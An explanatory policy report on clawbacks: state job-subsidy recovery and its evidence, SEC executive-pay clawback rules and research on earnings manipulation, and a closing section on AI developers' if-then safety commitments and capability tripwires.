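Officials can get around a mandatory penalty if they can amend the target, since a company that meets the new target hasn't broken its promise. In 2020, Ohio Attorney General Dave Yost therefore suggested banning changes to deals after the two sides have agreed on the terms (WOSU Public Media, 2020). A ban would prevent last-minute amendments, but it would also prevent the state from giving a good company time to survive a recession. The New York Comptroller's recommendation seems better because it would allow changes only for unforeseen circumstances that the company can justify, and a written record would let auditors check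 the reason.

Governments can also involve someone who didn't recruit the company. Since 2021, Ohio's development agency has had to send details of its awards each year to the state auditor, who is elected separately from the governor and has no stake in defending failed projects. Keith Faber, the current auditor, told the Statehouse News Bureau (2026) that companies that take the money "darn well better do those things or expect to pay the state back".

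Faber can't make the companies pay. He reports to the Attorney General's office, which decides whether to recover the money and was still reviewing his findings in December 2025, according to the Herald-Star's *Audit companies receiving taxpayer incentives fall short* (2025). The share of noncompliant tax-credit companies that faced no action fell from 48 percent for deals that closed in 2021 and 2022 to 29 percent for those that closed in 2023. The drop could mean that outside scrutiny helps, but the numbers are small, and the state took no action against any of the eight loan recipients that failed in 2023.

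Publishing the penalties costs governments little, and the Texas study suggests that companies dislike it. The North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 143B-435.1* requires the state's commerce department to publish a catalogue of its clawbacks and report to legislators twice a year. The department's *North Carolina Incentives Clawback Report* covers six kinds of grant. Tennessee is far less open. According to the Everett Post, the state gave about 570 companies almost $758 million in grants over eight years and tried to recover money dozens of times, but it didn't provide the companies' names or the amount it had recovered when a news service asked.

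The Texas case shows that publishing only clawbacks can push companies towards private amendments, so Jensen and Thrall recommend publishing the amendments too. Michigan already does this, and local newspapers report when a company cuts the number of jobs it has promised. Companies there still get many amendments, including extra time, looser definitions of a job and lower targets. Publishing amendments lets voters judge whether the state had a good reason for them, but it doesn't stop officials from agreeing to them.

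The remaining option is to hold the money back, as Austin, Texas, does by checking that a company has met its obligations before paying anything. Austin was also very selective, agreeing to only a handful of deals out of more than 250 projects brought to it between 2004 and 2012. New York held money back too, but let the agency that had recruited the companies rewrite their targets. A state that wants to pay only for performance needs someone outside the recruiting agency to approve any change to the targets.

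## Do clawbacks on subsidies change what companies do?

Researchers can't tell from a state's repayment records how many companies kept their promises because of a clawback. To find out, they would need to compare two groups of similar companies with the same grants and job targets, where only one group had to repay the money if it fell short. In practice, they have compared existing state programmes, which differ in much more than their clawbacks.

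### Comparing recipients with similar firms

Nathan Jensen tested clawbacks before he and Thrall studied the Texas contracts. *The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation* (Jensen 2017) compared firms in the flagship incentive programmes of Maryland and Virginia with similar firms outside them. Jensen pre-registered his data collection, design and methods before he received the data, which prevented him from trying several methods and reporting the one with the most interesting answer. He found that the incentives had essentially no effect on job creation.

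Jensen then left out the recipients that had faced clawbacks for breaking their agreements. This should have made the programmes look more effective, because it removed known failures from the subsidised group but kept any failures in the comparison group. The results still didn't improve. Perhaps the firms that met their targets would have created the jobs anyway, or perhaps there were too few clawbacks for their removal to change the average.

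The main result is also evidence about clawbacks. An unconditional grant is unlikely to make a firm hire fewer people, so if a grant with a clawback adds no jobs, the clawback can't have added many either. This reasoning depends on how well the firms were matched. Jensen could match them on observable characteristics, but not on their managers' private plans. If the states had favoured firms that were about to struggle, the comparison would hide a real benefit.

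Weak rules in the two states are an unlikely explanation. In their 2012 review, Mattera and colleagues scored states' subsidy programmes out of 100 for job standards and enforcement. Maryland averaged 70 and Virginia 69, which put both among the top seven states, while Alaska averaged 19. But the averages cover all the major programmes in each state and reflect written rules more than what officials did.

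Researchers who matched firms that received incentives across the country with similar firms also found no extra jobs. *Appendix M*, a table of studies compiled for Virginia's legislative audit commission (JLARC), includes another paper by Jensen, on a Kansas programme that rebated taxes to firms that created jobs. He used three matching methods and found no effect on employment. When he surveyed the firms, about 20 percent said they would have hired fewer workers without the incentive.

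That survey figure suggests a limit on what any clawback can do. Suppose 100 firms each accept a grant and promise 100 jobs. Eighty of them would have hired 100 people anyway, and the other 20 would have hired nobody without the grant. If there is no clawback and half of those 20 take the money and hire nobody, the firms create 9,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are due to the programme. A clawback that makes all 20 keep their promise adds another 1,000 jobs. It can't add any more, because the other 80 firms would keep their promise anyway. The state would then report perfect compliance, although 8,000 of the 10,000 jobs would have existed without the grants.

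The share of jobs that depend on a subsidy varies between programmes. JLARC's table also includes a 2002 study by Faulk, who corrected statistically for the kinds of firms that claim Georgia's job tax credit. She attributed 23 to 28 percent of recipients' job growth to the credit, close to the share in the example.

### Hiring credits with recapture clauses

Neumark and Grijalva (2015), in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, compared states instead of firms. They listed 147 state programmes, mostly tax credits for employers that add jobs, and recorded whether each let the state take back the credit if a firm missed its goals. Arkansas, for example, could demand all the benefits back, with a penalty and interest, if a business didn't create 100 jobs within 24 months, although it could grant an extension.

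The two economists then used monthly employment figures for all 50 states to test whether employment grew faster in the year after a state introduced a certain kind of credit than in states that made no such change. To allow for recessions, they predicted each state's employment from national trends in its industries. They also controlled for minimum wages, extended unemployment benefits and the governor's party.

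Hiring credits as a whole had almost no effect, raising employment by an estimated 0.01 percent after a year. Credits with recapture clauses did better, but how much better depended on the test:

| Test | Result for credits with recapture clauses |
|---|---|
| 1995 to 2011 | Positive, but significant only at the 10 percent level, eight months after the credit began |
| 1991 to 2011 | Smaller and not significant |
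| 2007 to 2011, around the Great Recession | 0.8 percent more jobs after 12 months, statistically significant |
| Counting how many such credits a state had | No evidence of a positive effect |
| Recessions compared with other times, 1991 to 2011 | No evidence that the credits worked better in recessions |

The 0.8 percent estimate for 2007 to 2011 is the strongest evidence that recapture clauses increase hiring, but it looks too large. In a state with 4 million jobs, 0.8 percent is 32,000 jobs. Employers in California, a far bigger state, claimed its New Jobs Credit for only about 18,000 jobs a year (1,500 a month) once the credit was established. California's credit may have been unusually unpopular, but the comparison suggests that the estimate also includes the effects of other things happening in the states that adopted recapture clauses.

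The estimate also relies on few policy changes. States created 38 credits between 2006 and 2011, 36 in states that already had at least one. Neumark and Grijalva sorted the credits in eight ways, such as by the type of worker they targeted and whether they were temporary. With that many tests, a few results will probably look significant by chance. The recession test adds to this concern because it rules out the simplest explanation for why the clauses would work in 2007 to 2011 but not over the longer period.

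Some of their checks are reassuring. Earlier changes in employment didn't predict which states adopted credits, and comparing states only with others in the same region gave very similar results. Including all the types of credit at once gave less precise but broadly similar results, so the results for recapture clauses probably weren't due to another feature the researchers had recorded. But they couldn't measure how generous a credit was, so a programme worth a few hundred dollars per job counted the same as a much larger one.

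Some of the extra hiring may have been turnover. Neumark and Grijalva found that certain credits produced much more hiring than net job growth. JLARC's summary of the version published in 2017 lists recapture clauses among the features that improved results, but says these credits may also have led to churning. A firm that dismisses 50 people and hires 50 others has made 50 hires without adding a job. A recapture clause stops this only if the state counts total employees instead of new hires.

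Counting total employees doesn't stop firms from cutting jobs before the state sets a baseline. Chirinko and Wilson, also in JLARC's table, found that hiring credits had a positive net effect, but that firms cut jobs before a credit took effect. These cuts accounted for about a third of the measured boost. If a firm shrinks from 500 to 450 workers before the state sets a baseline, it can meet a target of 50 new jobs by returning to its old size, and the state has no grounds for a clawback.

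### Near winners and near losers in California

The most convincing evidence that a subsidy with enforceable targets can create jobs comes from the California Competes Tax Credit. California introduced the credit in 2013 and awarded more than $1.5 billion between 2014 and 2021. *Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies* (Hyman, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses the way the state chooses recipients to study the credit's effects.

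Each applicant tells the state how large a credit it wants and how much it will spend on pay for new employees and on investment over five years. Its score is the credit divided by that spending, so a firm that asks for $1 million and promises $16 million in pay and $4 million in investment scores 0.05. Officials admit applications to a second round, starting with the lowest score, until the credits requested add up to twice the budget. The cutoff depends on the other applications, so no firm knows it when applying.

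A firm that just made the cutoff should therefore be much like one that just missed it, except for its chance of getting a credit. The researchers compared the two groups using confidential census records on about 1,600 to 1,700 applicants with at least $2 million in annual revenue. Within three years, making the cutoff raised a firm's employment and payroll in California by close to 25 percent. Most of the increase came from businesses expanding rather than opening new sites, and the researchers didn't find strong evidence that the jobs had come from other states.

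Simply comparing firms that received credits with those that were rejected would have been misleading, because the recipients were already growing faster two years before they applied. The gap was much smaller between firms above and below the cutoff, and the researchers also narrowed the comparison to firms near it.

The 25 percent is the effect of making the cutoff, and some firms that made it received nothing. Some firms that missed it still reached the second round, for instance because their chief executive had certified that the project would otherwise go to another state. The effect of receiving a credit is therefore probably larger. *Combining Rules and Discretion in Economic Development Policy* (Freedman, Neumark and Khanna, 2021) studied the programme's local effects with data on accepted and rejected applicants. Later work by the same team found meaningful job gains in the neighbourhoods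 of winning firms.

The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) titled its summary of this research *A Hiring Incentive That Works*. The title fairly describes the programme, but the research can't show what the clawback contributed, because the winning firms got both the credit and the clawback clause while the losing firms got neither. PPIC also notes that the credit combined several perceived best practices. Officials gave priority to firms they thought would respond to a credit, set yearly targets for jobs, pay and investment, and required annual reports.

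The contract also relies more on withholding money than on taking it back. If a company misses a yearly target, it can't claim that year's credit until it catches up. The tax authority can recover credits already claimed, and the state can claw them back if the company doesn't keep the jobs for three years after the five-year contract ends. Tesla, the largest recipient in the sample, promised to grow from about 6,500 to about 11,000 employees, so it had to add workers to earn its credits.

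The state does act when firms miss their targets. Hyman and colleagues estimated that it recaptured 37 percent of the value of the credits it had offered, although the most common outcome for a firm was no recapture. Firms had probably never used some of this credit, since several gave up their awards when they saw they would fall short. About 3,800 businesses still applied in the rounds the researchers considered, which is some evidence against the fear that clawbacks drive companies away.

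California's success and the failures in Maryland and Virginia could therefore have little to do with clawbacks, which Maryland also uses. A more likely reason is that California tried harder to find firms that needed the money. It may have had more such firms than the 20 in every 100 in the earlier example.

### Who signs a strict contract

Neumark and Grijalva suggested that a recapture clause could improve a hiring credit by making firms meet their goals, or by encouraging only firms that expected to meet them to apply. These two effects would look the same in many studies.

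Suppose 100 firms consider a grant that requires each to create 100 jobs. Sixty have definite plans and would create all 100, while 40 are only hopeful and would create 50 each. Without a clawback, all of them sign and the average is 80 jobs. With a strict clawback, the hopeful firms don't sign and the average rises to 100. A researcher who compared the two sets of recipients would conclude that the clawback raised hiring by 25 percent, even though no firm had changed its plans.

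Screening out weak applicants can still be useful, because the state saves 40 grants that would each have produced only half the promised jobs. But if the hopeful firms needed the grant to hire anyone, the state also loses 2,000 jobs. Comparing total employment across states, as Neumark and Grijalva did, would count those lost jobs, while comparing only grant recipients would miss them. But a positive effect on total employment wouldn't show whether firms had tried harder or the money had gone to better firms.

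States also decide how strict their clawbacks are, and officials who write strict ones probably choose projects more carefully, check more reports and set clearer targets. Philip Mattera of Good Jobs First has said that strong standards and strong enforcement are "inseparable" in a good subsidy programme. Combining them may be sound policy, but it makes it very difficult for researchers to separate the effect of a clawback from that of the rest of the programme.

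Neumark and Grijalva also recorded only whether a recapture clause existed. Since officials often don't enforce these clauses, the researchers were probably averaging the effects of enforced and unenforced ones. If so, they underestimated what a well-enforced clause could do. They may also have overestimated the effect of the clauses if the states that had them simply ran better programmes.

Better enforcement records would help, but few states publish them. Mattera and colleagues found that only 21 of the 238 programmes published overall enforcement figures, and 38 named the companies that had broken their terms. Published records can also mislead. Jensen and Thrall found that Texas had privately lowered targets for companies that might otherwise have faced clawbacks.

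Of these studies, only Neumark and Grijalva's separates programmes with a clawback from those without one, and its result is too unstable to show how much the clause contributes. Jensen's results make a large effect unlikely in programmes where most firms would have hired anyway. The California study shows that enforceable targets are compatible with strong job growth, but not that firms would have hired fewer people if the state had paid them in the same way without the right to recover the money.

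### What recovery is worth when a project fails

A clawback that changes nobody's behaviour is still useful if it recovers money from a failed project. This matters in clean energy, where states offered billions of dollars for new factories after the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 expanded federal support, and companies have since cancelled or scaled back some of them.

Bartik, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives*, estimated what 50 large clean energy projects would be worth to state residents. Their report for the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research group, covers projects in 22 states, with about 96,000 promised jobs and $29 billion in incentives. For the median project, residents' income gains over 20 years exceeded the cost of the incentives by 47 percent, but for 15 of the 50 the gains were smaller than the cost.

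These figures are projections from an economic model, which used the status of each project in late 2025. Bartik and his team chose the 50 projects from the 100 largest recent investments based on whether they could find good information on the incentives, so secretive deals are probably underrepresented. One of the funders, RMI, promotes clean energy, but the report leaves out environmental benefits, which makes its estimates more cautious than a supporter of these projects might like.

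According to the Upjohn Institute's *New study* (2026), a government can significantly reduce its loss from a cancelled project by recovering much of any upfront incentives as well as stopping future payments. The benefit depends on how much the state paid early. At the median incentive of about $385,000 per job, a factory with 1,000 jobs would receive $385 million. Suppose the state pays $100 million before the factory opens and the company then cancels it. The state keeps the other $285 million but has lost $100 million. If it recovers 60 percent of that three years later, the repayment is worth about $53 million at a 4 percent discount rate, which cuts the loss to about $47 million.

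That recovery adds less than its full amount to the expected value of the original deal, because most projects aren't cancelled. If the factory opened and earned the median return, residents would be $181 million better off. With a one-in-four chance of cancellation, their expected gain is about $111 million without a clawback and $124 million with it. The relative improvement is much larger for a weaker project. If benefits would exceed costs by only 10 percent, the clawback raises the expected gain from about $4 million to $17 million.

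A $100 million clawback probably wouldn't stop a company from canceling a battery factory after demand has fallen, because canceling may save it hundreds of millions of dollars. Clawbacks may have more influence on smaller decisions, such as how many people to employ in a factory that is already running. The Upjohn team estimated a 78 percent chance that the median project would not have come to its location without the incentives. That estimate is about location, not hiring, but it suggests that subsidies this large matter to more companies than the Kansas rebate did.

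A clawback can also protect the state when a project shrinks. The Upjohn Institute's *When do public subsidies for clean energy projects pay off* (2026) puts the median subsidy at about $33,000 per job per year and reports that costs tend to exceed benefits above roughly $100,000. If a company kept the full median subsidy but employed only a third of the promised workers, the state would pay almost $100,000 per job per year. A proportional clawback would reduce that to about $33,000, if the state could collect it.

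The Upjohn team recommends training and infrastructure, which it estimates are 50 percent more effective per dollar than cash, but a state can't take back a training course or a road. If the factory closes, the workers keep their skills and other companies may use the road, although a road built for a remote site may be worth very little.

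## Do clawbacks of executive pay reduce false accounts?

Researchers who study job subsidies have struggled to find similar companies with and without a clawback. Executive pay allows a better comparison. Between 2005 and 2009, hundreds of American companies gave their boards the power to take back executives' bonuses if the accounts behind them turned out to be wrong. Many similar companies did not, and companies in both groups published accounts every year.

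A chief executive whose bonus depends on profit benefits when the company overstates its profit. If the company later finds a significant error, it has to issue corrected figures, known as a restatement. Under American law, the restatement triggers a clawback.

### With and without misconduct

Congress wrote the first clawback rule into section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. Section 304 applies to chief executives and chief financial officers, and only if misconduct caused an accounting restatement. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) write in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* that the SEC rarely enforces it, probably because the agency has limited resources and misconduct is hard to prove.

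The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 dropped the misconduct requirement and made companies responsible for collecting. The SEC did not implement this until October 2022, through Rule 10D-1, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then gave listed companies until 1 December 2023 to adopt a compliant policy. Trotter (2025) sets out the terms in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
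|---|---|---|
| Who repays | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Any current or former executive officer |
| Is misconduct necessary? | Yes | No |
| What they repay | The bonus for the year after the false accounts appeared, and profits from selling the company's shares in that year | Only the excess over what correct accounts would have earned them, for the three years before the restatement |
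| Who collects | The SEC | The company, which can lose its stock exchange listing if it doesn't comply |

Suppose a chief executive earns a bonus of 1 percent of profit above $100 million. The company reports a profit of $180 million and pays her $800,000. Two years later, it discovers that the profit was only $150 million, which would have earned her $500,000. She must repay the extra $300,000, even if a junior accountant made the mistake.

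The amount an executive owes depends on how the bonus is structured as well as on the size of the error. If her contract had paid a flat $800,000 for reaching $160 million, she would owe all of it. If an executive still holds the shares, the company recovers the excess shares or their value, according to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules*. For example, if she received 8,000 shares and should have received 5,000, she returns 3,000.

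By the deterrence formula, this clawback is a weak penalty for deliberate fraud, because an executive can owe at most the extra pay that the false accounts brought her. The three-year limit may let her keep some of that pay even after the company discovers the error. If the error lasts five years and adds $300,000 to her bonus each year, she keeps the first $600,000. Most of the deterrence has to come from fines, dismissal and the risk of prison.

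Limiting repayment to the excess pay makes it easier to justify charging executives who did nothing wrong. One SEC commissioner thought it unfair for executives to forfeit pay without misconduct. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it adopted the rule, answered that executives were never entitled to this money (Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*). His answer works because an honest executive keeps the pay that accurate accounts would have given her. It would not justify a surcharge like the triple repayment that doctors owe.

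### The legal objection

Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the rule, partly because they thought it too broad. Trotter, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, argues that it is unlawful. The Dodd–Frank Act calls for recovery after a restatement "due to the material noncompliance of the issuer" with a reporting requirement. The SEC applied this to two kinds of correction, which accountants call "Big R" and "little r" restatements.

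In a Big R restatement, a company has to reissue past accounts because they contained an error large enough to mislead investors. A little r restatement corrects an error that was too small to matter in any past year but has built up. In the SEC's example, a company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. Correcting all of it in the fifth year would distort that year's accounts by adding $80 of income that belongs to earlier years, so the company corrects the earlier years instead.

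Trotter argues that this company never published a materially false figure, because the earlier errors were too small and the large one would have appeared only if the company had mishandled the correction. He says there was therefore no material noncompliance, and that by the SEC's own numbers the rule covers more than four times as much as Congress authorized. He also objects that it reaches some officers who are not executives.

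The SEC considered this argument before adopting the rule. It replied that the error is material to the current year if the company leaves it uncorrected or corrects it all at once, and that the wording of the Act does not limit material noncompliance to accounts already published. Peirce (2022) thought the Act did not require the SEC to include "little r" restatements, and warned that companies might have to analyse pay even when the error had caused no overpayment.

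Trotter seems to have the better case on the wording alone, because the SEC has to count a misstatement that nobody made. But the SEC has a good practical reason for its reading, because if only Big R restatements led to repayment, executives would have a strong motive to persuade the board and auditors that an error was small. Peirce's warning also fits the SEC's example. A company that overstates a liability usually understates its profit, so its executives would have been paid too little and the analysis would find nothing to recover.

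The SEC has not taken up Trotter's suggestion that it narrow the rule. On 13 November 2026, it proposed rewriting its disclosure rules for executive pay. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists reducing the burden on companies among the aims. The proposal would remove the boxes that companies tick on the cover of their annual reports when they correct past accounts, and would require them to disclose less about how they applied their clawbacks. Companies would still have to recover the pay, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). The existing disclosure rules remain in force for now. If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, most companies would not have to follow them until their 2029 reports to shareholders, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*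 (2026).

### Companies that volunteered

In the Russell 3000, an index of large American companies, the number of non-financial companies with a clawback rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. The first studies of these companies found that they published fewer misstatements after adopting one. A 2012 study by the four researchers who later wrote the 2015 paper also found that investors responded more strongly to the companies' profit figures and that auditors charged them less. DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) found that companies became less likely to match or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which is often a sign that managers have nudged the figures.

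These studies mostly counted errors that companies had admitted. Denis, commenting on the 2012 paper, pointed out that a clawback gives executives a new reason not to admit errors, since a restatement would cost them money. Auditors who trust the clawback might also check less carefully, and the lower audit fees are consistent with that. Restatements could therefore fall because fewer accounts are false or because companies admit fewer errors.

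The 2015 paper avoided this problem by looking for signs of manipulation in the accounts themselves. A manager can raise reported profit by changing the estimates that go into the accounts, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Unusually high accruals (the gap between profit and cash) suggest optimistic estimates. She can also change the business itself, by cutting research or advertising, or by offering discounts to bring sales forward. This second method almost never leads to a restatement, because a company is free to spend less on research, whereas an auditor may challenge its estimates.

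Chan and colleagues started with 343 companies that had adopted a clawback by 2009 and 1,840 that hadn't. The adopters were larger and more profitable, and companies that had restated their accounts before were more likely to adopt. The researchers used these and other characteristics to estimate each company's probability of adopting a clawback, then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability was closest. They ran the matching twice, which left 236 pairs with no significant differences in the characteristics they had used. They then compared how each adopter changed after its clawback with how its match changed over the same period, using 3,556 company-years from 2000 to 2009.

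The table shows the estimated effect of a clawback as a percentage of the company's total assets. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if clawbacks had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of the clawback | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals, in years when they were unusually high | −2.0 | 0.019 |
| Accruals, in all years | −0.2 | 0.757 |
| Spending on research, advertising and administration | −2.4 | 0.023 |
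| Cash from operations | −1.4 | 0.025 |
| Accounting and real manipulation combined | +2.6 | 0.064 |

A company with $1 billion in assets would therefore spend about $24 million less a year on research, advertising and administration than expected. The lower cash flow suggests discounts or easy credit for customers. There is no sign that total manipulation fell. The last row is only weak evidence that it increased, because the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for how the chief executive was paid.

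About 58 percent of the companies that adopted clawbacks moved from accounting manipulation to real manipulation, compared with 30 percent of the matched companies. The difference suggests that the clawback changed the behaviour of roughly one adopter in four. The shift occurred mostly in fast-growing companies and those whose big investors traded frequently, because their share prices tend to fall most when they miss a profit target.

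The study also checked whether the cuts might simply have been good management. Adopters that increased real manipulation improved their return on assets by 1.9 percentage points, relative to other companies, in the year they adopted the clawback, but had lost 2.2 points by the second year after that. Their shares did 4.5 points better in the first year, but about 9.5 points worse by the third year after adoption. The cuts seem more likely to have shifted profit from later years to earlier ones than to have removed waste.

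Most companies that adopted clawbacks did so between 2006 and 2009, so a recession covers much of the period after adoption and may explain why they cut research. Comparing them with matched companies that went through the same recession helps, but matching can only account for differences that the researchers measured. They calculated that an unmeasured difference would need to change the odds of adopting a clawback by a factor of about 4.6 to overturn their main result. The matching also dropped 107 adopters, and those that remained were smaller on average, so the finding may not apply to the largest companies.

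### Where the research money went

Biddle, Chan and Joo (2023), in *Clawback adoptions, managerial compensation incentives, capital investment mix and efficiency*, studied 136 voluntary clawback adoptions between 2005 and 2012 by research-intensive companies, most of them manufacturers. They found that after adoption, companies whose executives depended heavily on performance pay spent less on research and more on buildings and equipment, while their combined spending on the two barely changed.

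Accounting rules can make it attractive for executives to shift spending from research to equipment. If a company spends $10 million on research, its profit that year falls by $10 million. If it spends the same amount on a machine that will last ten years, profit falls by only about $1 million a year, and the machine may start earning money immediately. An executive with a profit target can therefore raise that year's reported profit by about $9 million without reducing total spending.

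Investment also became less efficient by two measures, one of which was the revenue companies earned from their research. The effects disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if each company had adopted its clawback two or three years earlier, which makes it less likely that the shift was already under way before adoption.

Other researchers disagree about which spending companies cut. Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that companies with clawbacks cut spending on buildings and equipment and did not significantly change their research spending, which is nearly the reverse. Babenko and colleagues (2023) also found no significant change in research spending. The two studies that found a cut in research spending are not fully independent, because Lilian Chan worked on both. Still, at least three other papers have linked clawbacks to some kind of real manipulation, and Cohen, Dey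 and Lys found in 2008 that managers made the same switch after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The evidence for a switch is fairly good, but it is much less clear which spending companies cut.

### What changed when the clawback became compulsory

A company that chooses to adopt a clawback probably cares more about its accounts than one that doesn't, so the clawbacks required by Rule 10D-1 could easily have worked differently from voluntary ones. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that had to adopt a clawback because of the rule with companies that already had one. Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* summarizes their working paper. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results sooner.

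The researchers found that boards didn't protect executives by raising their pay or moving it into forms that a clawback can't touch, though critics had expected them to. This surprised Schonberger, because boards had often restructured pay in response to another Dodd–Frank rule he had studied. Some companies even tied more of their executives' pay to performance measures that the clawback covers, according to Richter (2025), in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*.

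The hiring makes sense under a rule that ignores fault, because an executive who behaves honestly can still lose pay through someone else's mistake. That gives her a reason to pay for more people to catch mistakes. Audit fees were higher under the compulsory rule but lower after voluntary adoption, perhaps because auditors took a voluntary clawback as a sign of a careful company and could not infer this from a compulsory one.

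Share prices of the affected companies rose by about 1 to 2 percent around the SEC's main announcements. *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani, 2025) found a smaller gain of 0.6 percent for companies without clawbacks when the SEC first proposed the rule. Even 0.6 percent of a $5 billion company is $30 million, far more than the company could expect to recover from its executives, so investors probably expected better accounts or better management. They may have been wrong, since they were reacting to an announcement before there were any results.

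Companies in the comparison group already had clawbacks before 2022, but Bakke and colleagues describe the proposed rule as significantly stronger than many voluntary policies. If these companies also improved their accounting to meet the rule, the comparison understates its effect. A larger gap is that the researchers tracked accounting staff, audit costs, reporting speed, pay and analyst coverage, none of which would show whether a company that hired more accountants also cut research. It is also too early to count false accounts, because errors often take years to surface and companies have had binding policies only since late 2023.

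### Why so few executives have repaid

Macy's recovered $600,000 in executive bonuses in April 2025 after it misclassified more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. The company recovered about $4 for every $1,000 misreported. Few other companies have recovered anything. These figures come from National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026).

| Companies that | 2024 | 2025 |
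|---|---|---|
| Ticked the box for a correction to past accounts | 289 | 235 |
| Ticked the box for an analysis of whether executives owed money | 53 | 90 |
| Used the clawback | 2 | 8 |

Another four companies said in 2025 that they were still working out whether executives owed anything.

Deterrence explains only part of the table, though supporters of the rule could credit it for the low numbers. If executives and accountants are preventing errors, the first row should fall, and it did, by 19 percent. But some of that drop reflects an inflated 2024 figure. The SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers in May 2024, and new auditors then found errors in its former clients' accounts. Deterrence also doesn't obviously explain why only 8 of the 235 companies that made corrections recovered any pay, unless it mainly prevented the errors that raise bonuses.

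Most of the gap probably exists because corrections often don't show that a bonus was too large. Many don't affect the figure that determines the bonus, as when a company has put a cash payment under the wrong heading. Others show that profit was higher than reported, and some companies may not pay bonuses linked to profit.

Weak enforcement probably explains some of it too. Of the 235 companies that reported a correction in 2025, 145 did not tick the box for an analysis of executives' pay. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2025) describes companies that left the first box blank after what looked like little r corrections, presumably because they had decided, rightly or wrongly, that the rule did not apply. Directors have often worked closely with the executives whose pay they would have to reclaim. Fried and Shilon argued in 2012 that boards with voluntary clawbacks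 rarely used them, even after a restatement.

Rule 10D-1 was meant to end that discretion, but companies still have some earlier in the process, when they decide how to correct an error. A company can sometimes correct an old error by putting the whole adjustment in the current quarter, which accountants call an out-of-period adjustment. This is legitimate for small errors and doesn't trigger a clawback. An executive who would owe money after a restatement therefore has a reason to argue for an adjustment instead, much as companies in Texas had a reason to negotiate a lower jobs target before anyone measured the shortfall. National Law Review raises the question of whether companies are doing this. The SEC's proposal to remove the boxes would make it harder to find out.

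### Conduct that the trigger doesn't measure

A larger clawback may do nothing to stop a manager from switching to another way of meeting a profit target. Suppose an executive will earn an extra $300,000 if she reaches a target that she would otherwise miss. She can reach it by inflating the accounts or by cutting research. She puts the risks of inflating the accounts at $60,000 and the later harm to her reputation from cutting research at $100,000. Without a clawback, she inflates the accounts and comes out $240,000 ahead.

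With a 30 percent chance of discovery, a clawback of the $300,000 adds $90,000 to the expected cost of inflating the accounts. She would then come out $150,000 ahead by inflating them and $200,000 ahead by cutting research, so she cuts research. Shareholders get accurate accounts but a weaker company. If the research would have been worth $15 million more than it cost, they have lost far more than her bonus.

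Raising the clawback to $3 million, or the chance of discovery to 100 percent, has no further effect, because the executive has already stopped inflating the accounts. Levine and Smith's simulations showed the same pattern. It can arise whenever the trigger covers only some of the ways to profit from breaking the spirit of a condition. For example, a company might meet a jobs target by creating the cheapest posts that count.

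Adding more triggers helps only if they cover the next most attractive way to raise profit. A board could set the profit target before research spending, so that cutting research would no longer help, but the executive could then cut advertising. It usually makes more sense to reduce the gain from every method. In the 2015 study, the extra profit from real manipulation had reversed within about three years. If the board held the bonus back for three years and based it on average profit over those years, an executive who cut research would lose much of what she had gained, and the board would not have to prove how she had done it. She would probably want a larger bonus in return for the wait, just as companies want more money when a state pays them only after they have created the jobs.

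## What happens now when an AI company breaks a safety pledge?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems also make conditional promises. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has safeguards in place. But governments have usually given companies nothing in return for these promises, so there is no grant or tax break to take back. Under most AI pledges, a company that breaks its promise doesn't have to repay anything, no one has the power to collect a repayment, and the company itself judges whether it has complied.

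### What the companies promise

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if its model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it with an example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

In Karnofsky's example, a model might become as useful as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" in the commitment is a tripwire, which the model crosses when it could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person he has in mind has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

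The "then" has two parts. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps a determined person from getting this advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them, because a thief could undo any training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development as the tripwire gets close.

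Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, since volunteers would have to make and release a weapon. Developers use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably a long way from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the safeguards required when tests show the model is getting close. Whether a model is close is much harder to judge than whether a company has met a jobs target, and the company running the tests would also have to delay its own product.

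A pledge can also depend on what rivals do. Karnofsky suggested that early pledges could include an "escape clause" releasing a developer if a competitor that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped design these policies, described a version with added duties (Painter 2025, in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). A developer could continue if it thought the danger was already intolerable and stopping would make it worse, but it would have to tell the authorities, call for government intervention, and be open with its employees and the public.

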